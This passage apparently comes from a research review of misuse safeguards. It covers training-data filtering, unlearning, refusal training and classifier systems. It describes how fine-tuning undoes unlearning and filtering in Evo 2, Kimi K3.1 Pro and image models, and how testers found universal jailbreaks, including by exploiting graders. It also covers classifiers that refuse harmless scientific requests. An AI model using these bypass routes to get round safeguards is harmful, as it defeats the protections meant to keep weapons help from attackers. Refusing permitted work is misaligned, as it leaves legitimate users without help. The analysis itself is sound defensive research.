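The filter's main weakness is that even a few wrong labels make it much less effective. Lowering the threshold helps because the filter then removes nearly all the medical text. It also removes some harmless text, but a large enough model can learn most of what it needs from the rest.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach accepts that some labels will be wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, leave the hazardous text in the training set and control where the model stores what it learns. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of each layer of the network for the hazardous subject. Training then treats each text according to its label:

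- Text labelled hazardous changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled harmless passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates missed labels because, once the reserved parameters start to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes those same parameters, even though nothing forces it to. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish ability. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled text.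 With a filter, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million tokens. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then used Selective Gradient Masking to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, with labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They compared it with a filter that removed only the biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective Gradient Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and it preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. However, it needed 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

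The Wikipedia model was tiny by current standards, with 254 million parameters. Biology made up nearly 4% of its training text, probably far more than the share of weapons material in a real training set. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) later tested a related method, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM suppressed the chosen abilities about as well as filtering did, and the effect grew with model size.

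### Why removing knowledge after training is less durable

Filtering requires training a model from scratch, so a developer with a finished model might prefer to remove the hazardous knowledge from it, which researchers call unlearning. One of the strongest methods, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model until its internal activity on hazardous text resembles random noise while its activity on other text stays the same. The model then performs badly on the hazardous subject, but further training quickly restores the knowledge.

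Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on biology until each one did as well as a model that had never lost the subject.

| How the developer removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

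Rathi and Radford found a smaller gap between ordinary document filtering and RMU. In their largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token removal as after RMU. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover from any of these methods, and the decline was steepest for RMU.

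An attacker may not need hazardous text to reverse unlearning. EleutherAI tested circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' hazard scores, presumably because those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

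When the researchers added circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model could no longer answer questions about hazardous biology from an abstract in its prompt, which filtering alone had not prevented. The two methods therefore work better together than either does alone. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract still got past every combination of defenses the researchers tried.

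### What filtering costs legitimate science

Much of the knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon also helps people develop vaccines and track outbreaks. The experiments found little damage to general knowledge from filtering, but they measured it mostly with exam questions, which can't show whether a virologist would find the filtered model less useful in their work.

Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering to prevent chemical and biological weapons. A member of its safeguards staff said that removing only the most specific material had small effects, and that making a model unhelpful with such weapons would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The company preferred classifiers on live traffic, which it can update when someone finds a way around them. It didn't publish the measurements behind this decision, so outsiders can't tell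 how good the filters were or whether better ones would have changed the result. Classifiers on live traffic also suit a company that keeps its weights private, but they can't protect an open-weight model.

A developer can reduce the harm that filtering does to science by making two versions of a model, a filtered one for most people and one with the full knowledge for approved scientists. Rathi and Radford estimate that a developer could produce the second version fairly cheaply by training the filtered model on the missing material. Selective Gradient Masking yields both versions from a single run, since the developer can keep a copy from before the removal step. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* proposes the same kind of split for different groups of users, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that it could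 also work for models of biological sequences. The developer must decide whom to trust and keep the full version on its own servers, because the filtering offers no protection once that version's weights leak.

The split may work less well for cyberattacks, because so many people need the knowledge. Casper and colleagues list attack and defence in computer security as skills that may be too closely linked for a filter to separate, although the Chinese developer Moonshot has tried it with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

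*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also raises the political objection that a government could use the same pipeline to remove a historical event or a political viewpoint. Keyword lists are enough to remove specific facts, and classifiers can remove broader ideas. Someone who filters a public dataset could also shape other companies' models without their knowledge. The technique works the same way whatever the target, so the main protection is for developers to disclose what they remove. EleutherAI found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Developers can describe the subjects and error rates without publishing the complete list of removed documents, which would help an attacker.

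### Will the results hold for much larger models?

The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, well short of the frontier. The tests used multiple-choice questions, medicine or Spanish as substitutes for dangerous abilities, and none tested whether a person could make a weapon. A real attack would require planning and troubleshooting as well as facts. The substitutes are reasonable for comparing methods, such as showing that filtering's effects last longer than unlearning's, but they can't establish how much risk remains.

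It is also uncertain how well filtering will work on larger models. Filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence from data poisoning that supports this concern. The number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow, even though their training sets get much bigger. If hazardous documents work similarly, a larger model needs a more accurate filter.

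Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, make a different case against filters. They studied quality filters, which remove foreign-language pages, repetitive text and junk. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the whole sample if they went through it enough times. The researchers project that, for a 240-trillion-token collection, training on the unfiltered version would start to give better results at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

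This doesn't show that hazard filters are futile. The strictest quality filter kept only 2% of the text, whereas EleutherAI's keyword list kept more than 90%, and a hazard filter is meant to make the model worse at something. But the result does mean developers will have a growing reason to keep text they now discard, and that text may include hazardous passages.

In a side experiment that is more worrying for hazard filtering, the team added documents with their words in random order, and the larger models still learned something useful from them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". If models can learn from text that damaged, a very large model may learn more from the few hazardous fragments a filter misses than the small models in these experiments did.

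## Can a model do what its training data left out?

Whether a model can do what its training data left out depends on whether the missing thing is a fact or a skill. A person can learn the combination to a particular safe only from somewhere it is written down, but can learn safe-cracking from books on locks, metals and mechanics that never mention burglary. A developer who wants to withhold a fact can look for the few documents that contain it. A skill can't be traced to a few documents, and a model may develop it from material that a filter had no reason to remove.

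In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw Sprigatito, a cartoon cat from Pokémon. The model is older than the character, which was released in November 2022, so its training data lacked Sprigatito just as if a perfect filter had removed it. Neither the name nor 20 written descriptions produced a picture of the character. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, asked for Sprigatito wearing glasses, and got it in 87 of 100 images. The model could already draw glasses on a character, so it only had to learn what Sprigatito looks like. The name may have helped, since it contains "gatito", Spanish for kitten, but a scrambled name worked in 85 of 100 images after the researchers also fine-tuned the part of the model that processes prompts.

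So leaving a fact out of the training data stops only people who can't supply it to the model themselves, as EleutherAI also found with text. Filtering is harder in the next cases because the developers wanted to withhold something that is at least partly a skill.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill of breaking software

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Much of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

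As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security writing in the data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning) and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material.

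The company then measured the effect on its own test of exploit development. In each task, the model gets a short hint and both the source code and compiled version of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw. The programs include the Linux kernel, and their usual protections stay on. The model gets three attempts and passes if it makes the program run whatever code an attacker chooses. The table also includes results for K3 and a rival open model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

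| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |

Developers rarely publish scores for both a filtered model and an unfiltered twin. The 9.5-point gap between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is a fair estimate of what the removal achieved on this test. A comparison with K3 alone would have been misleading, because K3.1 Pro also had far more training of every other kind. K3 is still useful for judging the size of the gap:

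share of the improvement removed = (90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 = 0.17

About five-sixths of the improvement over K3 came without the removed data. Removing the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still exploit about four out of five known flaws, so it remained a capable attacker.

One would expect this of a skill. To write an exploit, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, keep track of what is in memory, run small experiments and recover from mistakes. Ordinary programming exercises teach all of this. Maier's conclusion that offensive ability emerges from general training data is probably right, but the comparison doesn't quite prove it, because Moonshot removed security data from the later stages of training and the model's pretraining data probably included a good deal about security. A model trained with no security text at any stage might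 do worse.

The test may also understate the effect of removing the data. The unfiltered version scored near the maximum, and three attempts plus a hint help a weaker model catch up. The gap could be wider on tasks where the attacker has to find the flaw unaided.

We can't tell from either score whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points. Anyone can now download the weights and train them on public write-ups of old security flaws. They would have much less to restore than someone attacking EleutherAI's filtered models, which contained little knowledge of the subject. A proper test would be to fine-tune the released version on security data, then compare its score and training cost with those of the unfiltered version.

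UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before, but neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The earlier K3 had been well behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and UK AISI tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

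Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The removal may have met that standard, since it lowered K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's test from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. But its standard depends on what others have released, so it loosens whenever someone releases a stronger model.

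### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained to predict the next letter in genetic sequences, much as a language model is trained to predict text. Its developers excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The model was poor at predicting how mutations affect these viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether an attacker could recover the excluded ability. The team, from Scale AI, Princeton and other institutions, built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. One test uses perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a sequence:

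perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next letter))

P is the probability the model gave to the letter that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct letter a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and one that always gives the four letters of DNA equal probability has a perplexity of 4.

The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one of the species in a genus, a group of closely related species, then tested it on the missing one. They did this for two genera, one of papillomaviruses and one that includes the herpes simplex viruses. In both cases, 50 training steps were enough to lower the perplexity to the level of harmless sequences from Evo 2's original training. This took less than an hour on one data-centre chip.

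Evo 2 generalised much less well to more distant relatives. When the researchers held out a whole genus, training on the rest of its family for 1,000 steps reduced the perplexity for the missing papillomaviruses by about 20%, which was still short of the harmless level. For the herpesviruses, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Leaving out a genus was therefore more like leaving out a fact than leaving out a single species, which the model could fill in from close relatives.

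Another test measured how well the model could predict which mutations help or harm a virus. The researchers compared the model's rankings with laboratory measurements from 16 datasets, using a correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. They also tried a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from the model's internal activity. They fitted the probe to 5,600 measured mutations and tested it on most of the others.

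| Method | Correlation with laboratory results |
|---|---|
| Evo 2 as released | 0.034 |
| Evo 2 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning | 0.164 |
| Probe on Evo 2, without fine-tuning | 0.159 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1, a language model | about 0.10 |

The fine-tuning took about 29 hours on one chip and brought Evo 2 close to ESM 2, a protein model whose developers hadn't excluded these viruses. The probe did about as well with no fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the filtered model already held relevant knowledge. That is plausible, since viral proteins obey the same chemistry as those of the organisms Evo 2 did learn from. But the probe on Llama, which hadn't trained on genetic sequences, got about two-thirds of the way to the Evo 2 probe's performance. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from the laboratory data used to fit it.

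Probing also predicted, to some extent, how deadly influenza strains are in mice. The researchers fitted a probe to 37 strains and tested it on 332 others, finding a correlation of up to 0.46, compared with about 0.26 for Llama. Both figures are inflated because they come from each model's best-performing layer, and the test covered only influenza A.

None of this makes Evo 2 a practical weapons tool. Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a correlation of around 0.2 for mutations is far too low for reliable misuse. A rank correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. ESM 2 had no such exclusion and was about as weak, so the comparison is between two poor predictors. There is also no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with, whereas there was one for K3.1 Pro. The experiments do show that Evo 2's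 poor initial scores understated what someone could get from the model with a little work.

The viral genomes needed to undo this filter are also easy to find, unlike good hazardous text, which may be scarce. Wei and colleagues collected more than 10 million sequences of human-infecting viruses from a public database.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a reduced amount of biology-related text, which it hadn't done for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. It therefore expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. The result is ambiguous, but the researchers suggest a hopeful reading: if leaving the text out weakened the model so little, an attacker may gain little by putting it back. This is weaker evidence than a paired comparison,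 because the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI only reduced the biology text.

### Filtering explicit pictures out of Stable Diffusion 2

Developers of image models faced the same question earlier. The LAION image collection came with scores estimating how likely each picture was to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. Stability AI left out the high-scoring pictures when it trained Stable Diffusion 2, but later studies cited by Creţu and colleagues found that the model could still produce sexually explicit images.

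Filtering a new version also doesn't stop people from using an older, unfiltered one they have already downloaded to make such images. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that develops guidance for AI companies, reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and further trained on adult sexual material were still the most popular means of making child sexual abuse images in offender communities.

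### Why developers pledged to keep images of children apart from adult material

The same report calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 an unusually high risk partly because its training data contained abuse images, and partly because the data contained both explicit images of adults and harmless images of children. The second reason matters because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model can draw an astronaut on a horse without being trained on a picture of one, if its training data included enough pictures of astronauts and of people riding horses. In the same way, a model might produce abuse images even if its developer had removed every real one from the training data.

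In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, made child-safety commitments with Thorn (2024), a child-protection organisation. They agreed to remove abuse material from training data and to address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI specifically promised to separate the two in its image, video and audio training sets. A progress report, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), repeated that removing abuse material isn't enough and called on more companies to address the risk of combining depictions of children with adult sexual content.

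A developer can avoid training a model on both children and sexually explicit content by leaving out either one. Creţu and colleagues studied removing pictures of children, because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". They first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in image datasets. The best method caught 93.9% of the pictures of children in one dataset, but also flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. On a larger dataset of 34 million images, it caught 87.3%, which left about 519,000 pictures of children in the training data. With the same filtering, a dataset of billions of images would still contain millions of pictures of children.

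The researchers then trained models of the Stable Diffusion 1 type from scratch, with and without the filter. They couldn't legally or ethically test for abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. They measured difficulty by the number of pictures someone must generate to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If each picture succeeds with probability r, then

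chance of at least one success in n pictures = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 23%, for example, 11 pictures give a 94% chance and 12 give 96%, so the answer is 12. That was the result for the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset. The filtered model trained on the larger dataset needed only 9 pictures. Filtering still made both models significantly worse at the task, and the children in the pictures looked older, about 15 on average instead of 7 or 8.

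Even this limited protection largely disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children. The models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Filtering also made no significant difference once the researchers adapted a model to depict a particular child. The researchers conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection in closed models and none in open-weight ones.

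Some of the pictures that the filter missed probably showed children in glasses, so the models may have learned the combination directly. The test with this substitute therefore can't separate the effect of missed pictures from that of combining concepts. The Sprigatito test separates them better, because the original training data contained no pictures of the character and the fine-tuned model still drew it in glasses.

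Removing a broader category would prevent more combinations but also make the model less useful. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people from the training data and then couldn't get it to draw a person. Few customers would want an image generator with that limitation. Even the narrower filter made one model worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in the training data had children in them.

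### When filtering is likely to work

Filtering is most promising when a capability depends on specific details that few documents contain and that a model can't infer from the rest of its training data. An unusual laboratory step may be such a detail. Filtering is less promising for software exploitation, because the programming practice that makes a model useful also teaches it most of the skill.

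The developer also has to recognise the material reliably. A list of technical terms can help find papers on a rare pathogen, but no simple rule finds every picture of a child. Missing a few documents does less damage when each contains only a fragment of what an attacker needs, and more when the model can fill the gaps from closely related data, as Evo 2 did with species of the same genus.

If the unwanted result combines two common things, removing examples of the combination from the training data won't be enough. The developer has to remove one of the two, which is practical only if legitimate users can do without it.

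For an open-weight model, how hard it is to put the filtered data back matters as much as whether it was removed. Filtering offers more protection when the missing data is scarce, secret or expensive to assemble than when it is a public collection of viral genomes or a folder of ordinary photographs. Developers can measure that protection before release by fine-tuning the filtered model on whatever data an attacker could realistically obtain and comparing it with an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

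## How well do refusals and classifiers stop misuse?

Refusals and classifiers stop most attempts to misuse a well-defended hosted model. Experts can still get past the best safeguards, but it now takes them hours instead of minutes. Some developers' safeguards fail against methods that anyone can find online. Once a model's weights are public, anyone who runs it can remove the safeguards.

### Refusal training hides what a model knows

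In refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests and either trains the model on replies that decline them or has the model write several replies and rewards those that decline. The developer also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. After many examples, the model is more likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones.

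Refusal training changes which requests a model answers but doesn't penalise it for knowing how to make a poison, so a request that looks different enough from the ones it learned to refuse can still get an answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gathered disguised requests about chemical weapons and kept those that worked on a model without refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected only by refusal training, gave harmful answers to 86% of them.

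Fine-tuning can also expose knowledge that a model's refusals hide. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 scored close to 100% for harmfulness after fine-tuning designed to break their refusals. EleutherAI's filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better because they had little hidden knowledge.

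Refusal training has improved since then. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests with cyberattack jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and checks for abuse afterward.

### How a classifier system works

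Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such classifiers. Sharma and colleagues built the first version in five steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", which lists permitted and restricted subjects in plain language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals isn't.
2. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for the subjects on both lists. This produced labelled examples without anyone having to collect real attacks.
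3. Programs translated, reworded and disguised the examples, so that the classifiers would recognise the same content in many forms.
4. The researchers fine-tuned one language model to judge prompts and another to judge answers, and included ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.
5. They set a threshold for each classifier. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations.

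If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new examples from it. The main model doesn't need retraining.

The answer classifier works while the main model is still writing. After each token, it estimates

p(the whole answer will be harmful | the tokens so far)

and the service cuts the answer off as soon as this estimate passes the threshold. It can't wait for the end, because the user reads the text as it appears.

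Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed this design in three ways. They first replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, since an answer that looks innocent alone can be plainly dangerous when read with its question. The new classifier caught more attacks but took 50% more compute to run.

To save money, the system uses a cheap classifier to screen all traffic and sends only what looks suspicious, about 10%, to an expensive one. The cheap classifier can flag some harmless traffic because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

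Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe on the main model's internal activity:

z = W · ψ + b

Here ψ is a long list of numbers describing the model's activity at the current token, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. The program averages z over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

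The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed ψ. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the service combines their scores:

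z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

### What testers got out of the 2025 system

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the first system, and about 183 actively took part. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of Anthropic's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because a novice would need reliable help with many steps in a row. They offered up to $15,000 for a report and estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, though the total could be as low as about 3,200.

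An automated grader compared the answers with those of a model that had no safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half as much detail as that model gave. Nine contained more than six answers at that level. When the grader required a level of detail similar to that model's, no report contained more than five qualifying answers, and the most successful tester got six across all their reports.

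The testers extracted some harmful information but found no method that worked throughout. Sharma and colleagues believe many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because the testers had mostly learned to exploit the grader.

They also estimated that an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting one at every step. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill a gap from a textbook or another company's model, so the real protection is probably weaker.

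The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The much lower refusal and computation figures that people often quote alongside the 3,000 hours come from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computation. It stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, but those tests are weaker evidence than thousands of hours of attacks by people.

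Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers. This programme was probably separate from the one Sharma and colleagues describe, because they report that theirs found none.

### How much better the 2026 system is

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table compares their four systems, with running costs relative to the previous generation.

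| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Running cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 in 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, which four jailbreaks had done on the previous generation. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so better-equipped attackers may succeed where bounty hunters fail.

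A single high-risk jailbreak is too few to establish how much safer the final system is. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

The savings in computation are clearer. The paper's 40-fold reduction compares the final system with the whole-exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run one of its larger models.

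Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two rates come from different measurements. In the table, where all four systems were measured on production traffic, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

### Government testers still get through

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

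Jailbreaks have become harder to find. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards with a publicly known method. The second model took more than 7 hours and required a new method, a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. That would deter a curious amateur, but a well-funded group could assign an expert to the task for a day.

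Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies puts the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The difference comes mainly from how much work developers put into their safeguards. In AISI's data, model capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so more capable models aren't automatically safer.

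Automation could make attacks easier again. UK AISI later built an automated attack that succeeded against both Anthropic's classifiers and the prompt classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5. The institute recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a defence that checks one exchange at a time has trouble stopping such attacks.

### Some developers' safeguards are much weaker

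An attacker refused by one company's model can try another company's. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models to see how much the companies differed (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together.

A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The costs in the table are estimates for finding a universal combination by random search. The figure for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

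| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert combinations worked on xAI's Grok 4.5. It resisted all the biological attacks, ten of which had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four fields, it did no better than Grok 4.3 and sometimes did worse.

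FAR.AI says that defences against every weakness it found already exist and that other companies use them. Its head, Adam Gleave, was "until recently fairly bearish" about such defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

FAR.AI's test is better at identifying weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, which a persistent attacker would use, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still be vulnerable despite their zeros. UK AISI found universal cyberattack jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI's safety documentation as summarised by the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

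### How many false alarms a low refusal rate produces

A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic sounds almost free of mistakes. But over ten million exchanges, it refuses

10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000

Most of these refusals are probably false alarms, because very few people ask for help with weapons. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt and the classifier catches 95% of those. Ten million exchanges would contain 100 real attempts, and the classifier would catch 95. If it also stopped 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, then

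share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%

The table shows how this share depends on how common real attempts are. The rates are only illustrations.

| Real attempts | Attempts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 or 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

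A mistaken refusal is a small nuisance for most people. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would get one about every 100 days. Closing accounts after a single alarm would be far worse, because in the middle row about 53 innocent people would lose their accounts for every attacker who did. An operator needs more evidence before closing an account, such as repeated alarms from it or a human review. Reviewing 5,000 alarms at two minutes each would take about 167 hours.

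False alarms also mostly affect people whose work resembles the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

Broader safeguards can cause more interruptions. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and other subjects cautiously, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When they trigger, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the user still gets some help. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically"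 broad. In its September system card, a report on safety tests, for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch but says that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses.

Safety scores that count only refusals don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also counts how often a model answers harmless requests on the same subjects, though it gives refusals more weight.

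### What the operator of a hosted model can do

A company that hosts its model can repair a safeguard after someone breaks it, as Anthropic had to do within days of releasing Fable 5. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt access to the model because it believed someone had found a way past the safeguards. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known software flaws. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the model was back by 1 July.

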